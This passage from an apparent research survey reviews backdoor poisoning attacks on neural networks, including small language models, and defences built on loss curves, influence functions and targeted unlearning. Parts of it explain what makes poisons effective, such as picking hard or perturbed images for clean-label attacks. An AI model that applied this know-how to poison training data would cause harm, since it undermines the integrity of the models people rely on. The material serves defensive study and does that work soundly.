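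Poisons in the same attack also differ in how often the network forgets them. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* reports that, in a CIFAR-10 attack with one poison for every 20 clean images, the network forgot roughly 38% of the poisons at least once and never forgot the rest, averaged over five training runs. Removing up to about 60% of the poisons, starting with the least often forgotten, had a negligible effect on the attack success rate. As the number of poisons grew, the number never forgotten rose roughly in proportion, while the number forgotten more than once hardly changed.

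Most of the added poisons were redundant, as expected near saturation. The ridge-regression calculation assigned every poison the same leverage, but these results suggest that real poisons are not interchangeable. The original object may compete more strongly with the trigger in some pictures, or the background may make the trigger harder to see. A network trained on the other poisons would then fit these less reliably, so they should have higher memorization scores, though the experiment did not measure those scores.

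The number of forgetting events also does not distinguish samples that the network never fits from samples that it learns immediately, because both count as "never forgotten". This probably matters little for a strong attack, but it could make the poisons in a weak attack look better learned than they were.

### A detector based on loss curves

To use Telltale, a detector by Gao and colleagues, the defender trains a model in the usual way and records every training sample's loss after each epoch. Telltale then discards the epochs before the validation loss levels off, compresses the rest of each loss curve with a small neural network, and applies a Fourier transform, which splits a curve into slow and fast components. Finally, a clustering algorithm separates the poisons from the main group of clean samples. The defender needs neither trusted clean data nor an estimate of the number of poisons.

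The table shows CIFAR-10 results as percentages. WaNet slightly warps the whole image, and ISSBA adds faint noise that differs from image to image.

| Attack | Poisons' share of the data | Attack success rate | Poisons detected | Clean samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.17 |
| Blended | 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.14 |
| WaNet | 5 | 91.3 | 97.3 | 0.22 |
| ISSBA | 1 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 0.23 |
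| Source-specific | 1 | 96.5 | 97.4 | 0.31 |
| Narcissus | 0.05 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 0.61 |

The loss alone is much less informative than these figures suggest. When Gao and colleagues tested the detector without the compression and the Fourier transform on a backdoor that works on any class, it found 68.5% of the poisons and wrongly flagged 47% of the clean samples. The poisons differ from clean samples in how their loss fluctuates late in training, and their fluctuations are similar enough to form a dense cluster. That fits the rule account, because every change in the network's response to the trigger should affect all the poisons at once. But samples can also have similar loss curves because they are similarly difficult.

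The detector's errors give some support to this second explanation. The network misclassified about 59% of the clean samples that the detector wrongly flagged in the WaNet and ISSBA tests. It also gave a label other than the attacker's to 40 of the 67 poisons that the detector missed in the WaNet attack, and to 9 of the 14 missed in the ISSBA attack. Such poisons have memorization scores near zero because the network has not learned their labels, rather than because they share a rule.

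### Separate neurons for separate samples

*Example-tied dropout* tests the two accounts more directly, because it gives a network a place to store exceptions and then removes it. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) divides a network's neurons into two groups. The *generalization neurons* are active for every training sample. Each sample also has a fixed, random subset of the *memorization neurons*, and the others stay off while the network trains on that sample. After training, the researchers switch off all the memorization neurons.

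If one image of a truck is mislabelled "bird", training on the correctly labelled trucks keeps reversing any change to the generalization neurons that fits the wrong label. It does less to reverse changes to the memorization neurons selected for that image, so the network tends to store the wrong label there. When Maini and colleagues switched off the memorization neurons, the share of mislabelled training images that the network still assigned their wrong labels fell from 100% to 0.1% on MNIST and from 99% to 3% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean training images fell only slightly, and the clean images that the network then got wrong were atypical or ambiguous, the same kinds of image for which Feldman and Zhang found high memorization scores.

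A trigger should behave differently because every poison trains the same generalization neurons to respond to the red square, and no clean image contains a red square to counteract this training. On the rule account, the backdoor should therefore build up in those neurons and remain after the other neurons are gone.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, tested example-tied dropout on corrupted data with different degrees of *regularity*, which is how far the corrupted samples share a common pattern. They suggest measuring regularity with the consistency score, averaged over training sets with different numbers of the other corrupted samples. For poisons with a shared trigger, this is approximately the average height of the curve $g$:

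$$\text{regularity}\approx\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}g(k).$$

Regularity is high, in other words, when the poisons' memorization scores are low at most doses.

The experiments used 1,000 corrupted training samples at each of three levels:

- **Low regularity:** randomly chosen images, each with a random wrong label.
- **Medium regularity:** images from two classes that swap labels with each other.
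- **High regularity:** images with a trigger, all relabelled as class 0.

Schoepf and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a small vision transformer on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They measured how often each network gave the corrupted training images their correct original labels, and its accuracy on clean test images. Example-tied dropout handled the less regular errors well but did not remove the trigger backdoor. The CIFAR-10 figures are percentages averaged over the three levels.

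| Network after training | Corrupted images given their correct label | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 15.2 | 90.9 |
| Half size | 35.3 | 89.9 |
| Half size, with example-tied dropout | 57.0 | 88.0 |

Reducing the room for exceptions, whether with a smaller network or example-tied dropout, made no noticeable difference to the trigger, so the improvement must come almost entirely from the irregular errors in the other two levels. If the network labeled 0 to 10% of the triggered images correctly, its average accuracy on the other two levels was about 18% to 23% at full size, 48% to 53% at half size, and 80% to 85% with example-tied dropout.

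In the vision transformer, the averages were 59.9% with example-tied dropout and 59.4% without it. By the same calculation, this network already gave the correct label to about 84% to 90% of the images at the two lower levels. It had memorized few of the irregular errors, so the method had little to remove, but the network had still learned the backdoor.

Schoepf and colleagues also showed that memorization neurons can hold a trigger. They gave all the poisons the same selection of these neurons during training, which requires knowing in advance which samples are poisons, and the neurons captured the backdoor effectively. Ordinary example-tied dropout gives each poison a different selection, and what the poisons have in common ends up in the neurons that all samples share.

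The method changes how the network trains, so it does not show where a backdoor is stored in an ordinary network. Sakarvadia and colleagues compared methods that search for the relevant neurons after training and got inconsistent results. In their four-layer language model, five such methods eliminated the noise sequences but left the backdoor at 100%. In the four-layer model of number sequences, one of the same methods cut the backdoor from 99.5% to 0.2% with almost no loss of accuracy, but left 9% of the noise. They also tried example-tied dropout, which removed both noise and backdoor but ruined the models. In the number model, for example, test accuracy fell from 97% to about 40%, so the removal of the backdoor there is weak evidence of how the model had learned it.

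### When some poisons remain undiscovered

Retraining without the poisons removes a backdoor if the defender has found all of them. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested retraining when the defender has found only some. They put a small white patch on 1% of the training images and relabelled those images as class 0. Retraining did not remove the backdoor even when they left out 80% of the poisons.

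On CIFAR-10, this left 100 of the 500 poisons in the training set, which may be enough for saturation. With random label errors, finding 80% should remove roughly 80% of the harm, because the remaining errors affect little beyond themselves. Schoepf and colleagues observed this difference. When some corrupted samples remained undiscovered, the performance of retraining dropped more suddenly for more regular corruption.

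The shared trigger can also help the defender. Goel and colleagues tried *Selective Synaptic Dampening*, which shrinks parameters that are unusually important for the known poisons compared with the whole training set. It removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisons known (50 of 500 on CIFAR-10), but it also lowered test accuracy significantly. If the network had stored each poison separately, weakening the parameters for those 50 should have left the effect of most of the other 450 intact. The method failed completely when the poisons were images from two classes with swapped labels.

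Schoepf and colleagues' own method, REM, uses the shared pattern differently. It suppresses the known corrupted samples in the trained network, adds new neurons, and continues training on all the data while sending every known corrupted sample through the same selection of new neurons. It then discards the new neurons. In a test with half of the poisons known, the original part of the network initially gave the attacker's label to 99% of poisoned images, but within five epochs this fell to about 10%, the level of chance. For half-size networks on CIFAR-10, averaged over all three levels of regularity and discovery rates from 10% to 100%, REM restored the correct labels of 81% of the corrupted images, compared with 54% for retraining.

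Unlearning also carried over to new images, as the rule account predicts. Across all the methods that Schoepf and colleagues compared, those that corrected more triggered training images also corrected more triggered test images, in a nearly linear relationship. For random label errors there was hardly any relationship, because correcting one mislabelled image has little effect on how the network classifies new images.

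### Removing a trigger with new samples

A defender may not need any of the original poisons. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, began with a pretrained image model, CLIP, and trained it on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 2%, 10% or 20% of the images were poisons. They then took images that they had kept out of training, added the same trigger and target label, and briefly trained the model further on these. This strengthened the backdoor and showed which way the parameters moved. Finally, they moved the parameters in the opposite direction:

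$$\theta_{\text{corrected}}=\theta-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta).$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters of the backdoored model, $\theta_{\text{new}}$ for its parameters after the additional training, and $\alpha$ for the size of the correction. Mozafari and colleagues score the corrected model by multiplying its test accuracy by the share of triggered images on which the attack fails. The corrected models scored 90.3% on average, close to the 94.5% of models trained without poisoned samples.

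New poisons can therefore replace the old ones, as expected if the model has learned a link between trigger and label. Further training on clean images with correct labels scored 0% because the attack still worked every time. Clean images do not contain the trigger, so nothing in them trains the model to respond to it differently.

The same subtraction helped against random label errors, even though a new mislabelled image has no connection with the old ones. It recovered about 69% of the lost accuracy in CLIP models, but only about 35% in networks trained from scratch. Fitting many random errors apparently does some general damage, such as blurring the boundaries between classes, as well as making the model memorize individual labels. In these experiments, exceptions and rules therefore differ in degree, even when the exceptions are random errors.

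### Small numbers of poisons

Schoepf and colleagues used 1,000 corrupted samples in all their main experiments, and the smallest attack in *Subtract the Corruption* used about as many. Most backdoors are well established with that many poisons, and a network that began by memorizing the first few could have switched to a rule long before the number reached 1,000.

There is less evidence from smaller attacks. Wu and colleagues found that the poisons' gradients still agreed strongly when 0.1% of the data, or 50 images, was poisoned, but the poisons were too few to dominate the updates. Goel and colleagues got similar unlearning results with 0.2% and 1% poisons. When Schoepf and colleagues used only 100 corrupted samples on a small subset of ImageNet, retraining and similar methods could tolerate a larger share of undiscovered poisons before the backdoor returned. This fits a curve that has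 not yet flattened. Narcissus needs only 25 poisons, but its trigger imitates features of the target class, so the network may have learned part of the link from clean images, which it could not do with an arbitrary red square.

Researchers could also use example-tied dropout to test smaller attacks, with one, five or twenty poisons instead of 1,000, but none of these studies did. If the trigger stopped working once the memorization neurons were off, the backdoor would depend on what the network had stored about particular poisons. If the trigger still worked, even a few poisons would have been enough to put a general response to it into the shared neurons.

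## Detecting poisoned samples by their influence scores

Ranking training samples by self-influence is a poor way to find the poisons in a saturated backdoor, and influence between samples is more useful. In the ridge-regression example with 500 poisons and a shared trigger, one poison's influence on another is as small as its influence on itself, but clean samples have no influence on the response to the trigger. If each poison had its own pattern instead, it would have no influence on the other poisons. A search for samples that influence one another can therefore find a backdoor that the network learned as a single rule, but it would miss one stored as separate exceptions.

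### The influence graph

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*, built a detector on this idea. They train a network on the suspect data and use an influence function to estimate the effect of every training sample on every other. The weight of a pair is the average of the two directions:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{I(z_i,z_j)+I(z_j,z_i)}{2}.$$

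Here $I(z_i,z_j)$ estimates how much training on sample $z_i$ raises the network's score for the label of sample $z_j$. The samples and their weights form the *influence graph*. Self-influence plays no part, because the graph has no link from a sample to itself. The detector then looks for the group $S$ of $m$ samples with the highest average weight:

$$\hat S=\arg\max_{|S|=m}\;\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in S}}w_{ij}.$$

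The search resembles the one in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, but it needs one trained network instead of 100,000.

The defender has to choose the group size $m$, and Sun and colleagues assume that the number of poisons is known. Without a fixed size, the best group would always be the single pair with the highest weight, since adding a third sample can't raise the average. That pair could easily be harmless. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 networks to compute the influence of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images on one another. One image had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a second image's influence on it was 0.6681. The two were near copies that occur naturally in the dataset. Groups of near copies are usually small, so a search for hundreds of samples is less likely to select only those images.

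Finding the best group exactly is NP-hard, so Sun and colleagues use two approximate searches. The greedy search starts with the strongest pair and keeps adding the sample that leaves the average weight highest. The agglomerative search starts with every sample in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union has the highest average weight until a group is large enough, then trims any excess members. A training set of 50,000 samples has about 1.25 billion pairs. Doubling the training set makes either search take eight times as long if the share of poisons stays the same.

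For the image tests, Sun and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10, removed 1.5 times as many images as there were poisons, and retrained. For the text tests, they poisoned 10% of a set of film-review sentences. Because a text trigger can be one word, they took each pair of samples, estimated the influence of one on every word of the other, and kept the largest value. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, and its image results are for 5% poisons. The representation-based detectors use the network's internal activations to find poisons, and the cosine method is a 2021 detector by Hammoudeh and Lowd. The last column is for the agglomerative search.

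| Attack | No defence | Best of three representation-based detectors | Cosine method | Influence graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, small fixed trigger | 93.4 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Images, natural feature as trigger | 93.4 | 85.6 | 82.6 | 41.1 |
| Images, trigger differs for each image | 93.4 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 57.2 |
| Images, two pictures mixed | 93.4 | 85.4 | 75.5 | 34.7 |
| Text, inserted nonsense word | 98.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.5 |
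| Text, word replaced by a synonym | 98.4 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 16.7 |
| Text, sentence rewritten to fit a template | 97.7 | 81.5 | 77.3 | 14.6 |

All the detectors worked well on the small fixed trigger, and the influence graph did much better than the others on the less obvious triggers. The rewritten sentences shared a grammatical structure but no trigger word. The network apparently learned this structure, and the poisons influenced one another through it. The influence graph did worst when the trigger differed from image to image, as one would expect if those poisons have less in common, but the other detectors also did worst there.

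The detector also kept working when there were more poisons. Sun and colleagues raised the poisons' share from 1% to 20% in the attack that rewrites sentences. The attack's success rate rose only from 15.5% to 19.9% after the agglomerative search, but from 39.0% to 75.2% after the cosine method. In the ridge example, the weight between two poisons shrinks as their number grows, but the search works as long as the average weight among the poisons is higher than in any clean group of the same size.

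Sun and colleagues' results call for caution for two reasons. They list the same undefended success rate for all four image attacks, which would be a surprising coincidence if they had measured each separately. They also compute influence from the final parameters without correcting for gradient length, and Hammoudeh and Lowd found that such estimates often miss poisons with low loss.

### Influence space

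Representation-based detectors rely on poisons and clean samples having different activations. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) splits the activations of each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as poisoned if the clusters are well separated. It measures the separation with the *silhouette score*. For one sample this is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

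where $a$ is the sample's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the members of the other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better separation. The method can fail even when the backdoor works well. As Sun and colleagues point out, a network that fits its training data almost perfectly may give all the samples with one label nearly the same activations in its last hidden layer, including the poisons.

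Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, replace the activations with each sample's influence on the model's parameters. The defender needs the suspect training set and a network trained on it, but no triggered test input. In the standard theory, a sample's influence on the parameters is a vector with one number per parameter:

$$v(z)=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

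The dot product of a sample's influence vector with the sample's own gradient is its self-influence, and the dot product with another sample's gradient is a cross-influence. The vector therefore contains more information than a self-influence score. Clustering compares the vectors of different samples, whereas a detector that used only the vectors' lengths would be much closer to ranking samples by self-influence.

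Liu and colleagues tested eight attacks on three datasets. The silhouette score was on average 122% higher in influence space than in representation space. Moving detection to influence space also cut the average attack success rate after the defence from 47.2% to 3.8%. The drop in attack success is easier to interpret, because a 122% rise in silhouette score could mean going from 0.1 to 0.22 or from 0.4 to 0.89.

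Poisons can separate well from clean samples in influence space without sharing a rule. Suppose the network fits 500 poisons so well that each has an influence vector of length 0.01, while the clean samples' vectors have length 1. The poisons then lie within 0.02 of one another even if their vectors point in unrelated directions, so they form a tight cluster around zero. Poisons that the network memorized separately could also form such a cluster. Comparing only the vectors' directions would rule out clustering caused by their short length.

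*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) makes a similar comparison, but with gradients with respect to the activations instead of the parameters. It measures the cosine similarity between each sample's gradient and a direction typical of clean samples. Across eight attacks, the silhouette scores were higher for these gradients than for the activations. The gradients of poisoned samples therefore seem to differ from those of clean samples in direction as well as size, although this still does not show how closely the poisoned samples' gradients align with one another.

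### Delta-Influence

A defender who has seen the model make a suspicious mistake can start from that mistake. Delta-Influence, by Li and colleagues, requires the trained model, its training set and one test input that the attack affects, such as a truck with a red square that the model classifies as "bird". It works as follows:

1. Estimate every training sample's influence on the model's prediction for the affected input, using the approximation EK-FAC.
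2. Give the input a random new label and alter the picture, for example by blurring, rotating or recolouring it.
3. Estimate every training sample's influence again and record the change.
4. Repeat this with several different transformations.
5. Flag the training samples whose influence falls sharply under nearly all the transformations, remove them and retrain.

For training sample $z_i$ and transformation $g_j$, the change is

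$$\Delta_{ij}=I\big(z_i,g_j(z_{\text{test}})\big)-I\big(z_i,z_{\text{test}}\big),$$

where $I$ is positive if training on $z_i$ makes the given label more likely. In a CIFAR-100 experiment, this change was consistently negative for all 125 poisons, while most of the 49,875 clean images showed no clear trend.

The new label probably helps because it avoids the low-loss effect. The model is almost certain that the triggered truck is a "bird", so every training sample's estimated influence on that prediction is close to zero. With the label "ship", the loss and its gradient are large. A poison labelled "bird" strongly increases this loss, so its score drops. Some clean birds may increase it too, which would explain why changing only the label causes many false alarms.

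Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on a CIFAR-10 attack that used a small patch. When they changed only the label, they found 97.5% of the poisoned images, but only 4.0% of the images they flagged were poisoned. When they changed only the picture, they found 68.9%, and 14.4% of the flagged images were poisoned. With both changes, they found 99.1%, and 17.6% of the flagged images were poisoned.

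The full experiments covered both the patch and a faint trigger spread across the whole picture, as well as Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes the model misclassify one chosen test image. The table compares Delta-Influence with a simple ranking by EK-FAC. The numbers of clean images are approximate, calculated from the share of poisons found and the share of flagged images that were poisons.

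| Dataset and attack | Number of poisons | Poisons found, EK-FAC | Clean images flagged, EK-FAC | Poisons found, Delta-Influence | Clean images flagged, Delta-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 500 | 67% | 12,000 | 99% | 2,300 |
| CIFAR-10, faint trigger | 500 | 100% | 17,000 | 100% | 3,300 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 17% | 11,000 | 19% | 2,800 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 350 | 70% | 7,000 | 97% | 600 |
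| CIFAR-100, faint trigger | 125 | 97% | 13,000 | 100% | 4,200 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 47% | 15,000 | 62% | 3,600 |

Retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases with Delta-Influence, and in three with EK-FAC alone. However, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds using a validation set on which they could measure detection accuracy. A defender who has seen only one affected input would have to choose the thresholds some other way.

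With the two triggers, a single affected test input was enough to find almost every poison, as the rule account predicts. The evidence would be stronger if the poisons had come from many classes. In Li and colleagues' scenario, the attacker alters images from one class, and the image attacks in the influence-graph study also turn one class into another. The poisons therefore share an object and a wrong label as well as a trigger. Mislabelled images of airplanes, for example, might influence one another even without a trigger, and neither study tested this.

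The results for Witches' Brew are different. On CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images, which included only 19.4% of the poisons, lowered the attack's success rate to 0%, while removing the other 80.6% of the poisons left it at 100%. A minority of the poisons apparently caused nearly all of the attack's success, although the flagged set also included about 2,800 clean images, and removing those may have contributed to the drop. This is closer to the exception account. The attack needs to change the prediction for only one test image, so the model does not have to learn a general rule.

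A search based on influence between poisons could fail on this attack. When Li and colleagues started Delta-Influence from a known training poison instead of the affected test image, it found only 8.4% of the poisons on CIFAR-10, and the attack still worked every time. On CIFAR-100, it found 84.0% and removed the attack. They argue that individual poisons influence one another less than the whole group influences the affected test image. They note that starting from a training poison can also work if the training and test images share a trigger.

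### Finding an affected input

Delta-Influence does not explain how to find the first affected input, but a detector by Keenan and colleagues could help. It needs a small set of trusted samples but no access to the training data. The defender randomly changes the model's parameters, as in their experiments on flat directions, and compares how the loss varies on the test input and on each trusted sample. The defender uses the model's prediction as the test input's label. For an ordinary bird, the loss should rise and fall with the loss on trusted birds. For a truck that the model calls "bird" because of a red square, the loss should correlate only weakly with the loss on trusted samples of any class.

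Keenan and colleagues use correlation instead of covariance because loss varies more on anomalous inputs, which can hide how weakly it follows the loss on trusted samples. In tests on seven attacks and four datasets, their detector averaged 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that rewards blocked attacks and penalizes lost accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The detector identifies a triggered input by how weakly its loss correlates with the loss on clean samples, and Delta-Influence could then use that input to find the poisoned training samples.

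### Errors in the influence estimates

Errors in influence functions carry over to detectors built on them. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that influence functions typically understate how much removing training samples changes a logistic regression model, especially when the model has many parameters relative to the amount of data. Their correction multiplies each sample's estimate by $1/(1-h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the sample's leverage. In one test, they added a single mislabelled image to the training data, and the corrected estimate of its effect was much closer than the uncorrected one to the effect measured by retraining.

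The correction matters most for isolated samples. In the ridge example, a lone poison has a leverage of 0.90, so the correction increases its estimate tenfold. An uncorrected detector can badly underrate a single memorized poison like this. In a saturated attack, with 500 poisons sharing a trigger, the correction multiplies the estimates by only 1.002.

It also doesn't solve the problem of group effects. With a factor of 1.002, the sum of the 500 estimates is still far below the effect of removing all the poisons. Rubinstein and Hopkins's error bound applies only when at most $1/(2\delta C)$ samples are removed, where $\delta$ limits the overlap between any two samples and $C$ is at least 1. Two of the 500 poisons have an overlap of about 0.002, so the bound covers the removal of at most 250 samples.

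Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score groups of training samples rather than individual ones. Their score is the increase in uncertainty about a prediction when the group is left out of training, so it accounts for overlap between the group's members. They used it to retrieve the poisoned samples in controlled backdoor attacks.

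### False alarms

A detector can look accurate and still flag mostly clean samples. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 training samples are poisons, and that a detector catches 90% of the poisons and wrongly flags 5% of the clean samples. It then flags 450 poisons and 2,475 clean samples. Its *precision*, the share of flagged samples that are poisons, is

$$\frac{450}{450+2{,}475}\approx 15\%.$$

This is close to what Delta-Influence achieved against the CIFAR-10 patch, where it caught 99% of the poisons and flagged nearly 5% of the clean images. Precision is low because there are 99 clean samples for every poison. To reach 50% precision while catching the same share of poisons, the detector in the example could flag only 0.9% of the clean samples. Telltale, which uses loss curves, flagged only 0.17% of the clean samples in the BadNets attack, giving a precision of about 86%. If there were 50 poisons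 instead of 500, the example detector's precision would fall below 2%.

If the 50 poisoned samples missed in the example are enough to keep the backdoor working, the defender discards 2,475 clean samples and gains almost nothing. Flagging more samples would catch more poisons but also discard more clean data.

The harm from removing clean samples depends on which ones the detector flags. Ranking by self-influence tends to flag atypical samples, and ranking by influence on other samples can do the same. Tailor and colleagues discuss a score that divides cross-influence by self-influence to avoid selecting samples that strongly influence many predictions, which are often outliers or mislabelled. Feldman and Zhang's experiments suggest that removing rare, correctly labelled images can lower accuracy, though removing a mislabelled one may do no harm.

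The influence graph probably produces a different kind of false alarm, because it flags samples that are closely related to many others. It could flag a whole group of similar photographs, such as birds of one species in the same pose. Removing the entire group could leave the model unable to recognize similar birds.

Sun and colleagues' main results give attack success rates after removal but not accuracy on clean data. In the image tests, they removed 1.5 times as many images as there were poisons, so at least a third of the removed images were clean. Liu and colleagues' main result is also an attack success rate, so it does not show how much their defence lowers accuracy on clean data.

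Li and colleagues did measure accuracy. In the Witches' Brew test on CIFAR-10, it was 91.0% after they removed the flagged images and 92.2% after they removed only the poisons that the detector had missed. The loss was larger on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, when the detector flagged more clean images. For the patch attack, the results were:

| Method | Affected test inputs used | Clean images flagged (approximate) | Test accuracy |
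|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 1 | 3,000 | 68.7% |
| Delta-Influence | 1 | 900 | 79.7% |
| Delta-Influence | 10 | 400 | 79.9% |

Losing 900 clean images instead of 400 made almost no difference, but losing 3,000, over a third of the clean data, led to a drop of about 11 percentage points. Li and colleagues did not compare this with removing the same number of clean images at random, so the figures do not show whether the lost images were unusually valuable.

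False alarms do more damage if the defender edits the trained model instead of retraining it. Li and colleagues tested different unlearning methods on the same flagged images. Retraining preserved test accuracy, as did continuing to train the model on the remaining data, which takes less compute. Selective Synaptic Dampening and a method that deliberately raises the loss on the flagged images also removed the attacks, but they lowered accuracy because they made the model forget the clean images that had been wrongly flagged.

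## Poisoned samples that score as typical

A poison can score as typical for three reasons, and a detector that looks for high memorization scores will miss it in each case. Many other poisons may carry the same trigger, so a network trained without this one still predicts its label. The image may already match its label, as with a photograph of a bird labelled "bird". Or the attacker may have made the poison resemble clean data on whatever the defender measures. A typical score is evidence that the network learned a rule about the trigger only in the first case.

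### Help from other poisons and help from the picture

Two probabilities separate the first reason from the second. Let $c_i$ be the chance that a model trained only on clean data gives poison $i$ its assigned label, and $r_i$ the same chance for a model that has also trained on all the other poisons. If the network always fits the poison when it trains on it, then

$$\mathrm{mem}_i\approx 1-r_i=(1-c_i)-(r_i-c_i).$$

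The first bracket is the score that the poison would have as the only one in the training set. The second is how much the other poisons lower it. With invented values, three very different poisons can end up with the same score:

| Poison, labelled "bird" | $c_i$ | $r_i$ | Score if alone | Reduction from the other poisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck with a red square | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
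| Ordinary bird with a red square | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Distorted bird with a red square | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The truck scores low because the network learned its label from the other poisoned samples, which have little in common with the truck except the square. The ordinary bird would have scored low anyway, so its score is no evidence that the network learned anything about the square.

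A defender with some trusted data can estimate $c_i$. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and applied it to a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were dirty-label poisons. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisons, while a random 300 would include fewer than one on average. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) compares the predictions of a weak model with those of a backdoored model. Many dirty-label poisons with a fixed trigger stood out, either because the weak model disagreed with their labels or because the trigger made the backdoored model unusually confident. Clean-label poisons were harder to separate with the weak model, as expected if their $c_i$ is high.

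### Easy pictures teach the trigger poorly

A clean-label poison with a high $c_i$ is well hidden but nearly useless to the attacker. Turner and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 by adding the BadNets trigger to images of the target class and changing nothing else. Even with 1,250 poisons, a quarter of the 5,000 training images in the class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. When they also changed the labels, as in the original attack, about 75 poisons were enough for a very successful backdoor.

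The low-loss effect explains the difference, because a sample's push on the network is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the sample's label. Suppose the network recognizes ordinary birds but has not yet learned the trigger. A bird with a red square might have $p=0.95$ and a push of 0.05, while a truck labelled "bird" might have $p=0.02$ and a push of 0.98. Each truck then strengthens the link from the square to "bird" about 20 times as much as each bird.

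Clean-label poisons began to work once the images were hard to classify without the trigger. When Turner and colleagues slightly perturbed the images before adding the trigger, 75 poisoned images gave the attack a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. Larger perturbations made the attack stronger but eventually made the labels look less plausible.

The attacker therefore has to trade off hiding a poison against making it effective. If an image already supports its label, it scores as typical on its own, but the network learns little about the trigger from it. The network learns the trigger better from images that would be atypical without it, and their scores fall only when enough other poisons have made the trigger a reliable guide to the label. So a handful of effective clean-label poisons should have high memorization scores, although nobody appears to have measured them.

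Difficulty alone does not make the attack work, however. Turner and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the pictures before adding the trigger. A little noise made the attack stronger, but a lot made it weaker. They suggest that a very noisy picture has little content left besides the trigger, so the model can fit it with only a weak link from the trigger to the target class. That link is then too weak to change the model's prediction on a clear photograph of a truck. Perturbations work better because they add features of a wrong class, which the link has to outweigh during training.

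The noise experiment also shows that a low memorization score doesn't mean an attack works. If a network trained on the other poisons predicts a noisy poison's label perfectly, that poison's score is zero, but the rule the network learned may be too weak for the trigger to work often on ordinary images. The formula $1-g(p-1)$ gives too high a score for such poisons, because $g$ measures the trigger's success on clear pictures of other classes.

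### What the network uses in a distorted picture

Turner and colleagues also tracked the training loss on 300 distorted poisons in the "automobile" class. With the trigger in place, the loss was about the same as on clean images and often much lower. When they evaluated the same pictures without the trigger, the loss stayed high throughout training.

This is some of the most direct evidence for the rule account. The network had trained on these pictures many times. If it had memorized each one from its individual details, most of those details would have remained after the trigger was removed, and the network should often have given the right label. Instead, it depended heavily on the trigger, the one part that all the poisoned pictures shared. It could have stored each picture in combination with the trigger, but that alone would not explain why the trigger also works on new images.

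An extreme version of the attack shows the same dependence. When all 5,000 training images of the target class carried the trigger, the network learned to recognize the class by the trigger alone and misclassified every clean test image of that class.

### Naturally difficult pictures

The same effect appears without any distortion when the attacker chooses pictures that are already hard. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared random images from one CIFAR-10 class with the images that differed most from the rest of that class, according to a pretrained network. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for a ResNet-18 classifier.

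| Trigger | 250 random images | 250 hard images | 1,000 random images | 1,000 hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 30.8 | 90.0 | 78.3 | 99.3 |
| Blended | 28.9 | 47.7 | 44.3 | 67.8 |
| SIG | 50.3 | 81.7 | 78.5 | 90.5 |

For all three triggers, 250 hard images worked better than 1,000 random ones. In another test, success rose steadily with the difficulty of the chosen images. The random images worked better here than in Turner and colleagues' experiments, but the two studies used different networks, and this one attacked a single class.

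The advantage was smaller on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. With the BadNets trigger and a fifth of the target class poisoned, the attack's success rate was 6.1% with random images and only 21.3% with the best selection of hard images. Some triggers are apparently difficult for a network to learn from clean-label poisons even when the images are hard.

Similar findings come from text and malware data. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) notes that clean-label attacks on text are also difficult because the content already fits the label. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier work on malware detectors in which harmless files made better poisons if they resembled malware.

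Feldman and Zhang found that hard images also have high memorization scores in clean datasets. The most effective clean-label poisons may therefore start out atypical and become typical when enough other samples share their trigger. Researchers could test this by estimating each chosen image's score in both the clean and the poisoned dataset. A much lower score in the poisoned dataset would show that the network had replaced some of its memorization of individual images with a rule about the trigger.

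### Poisons that blend in

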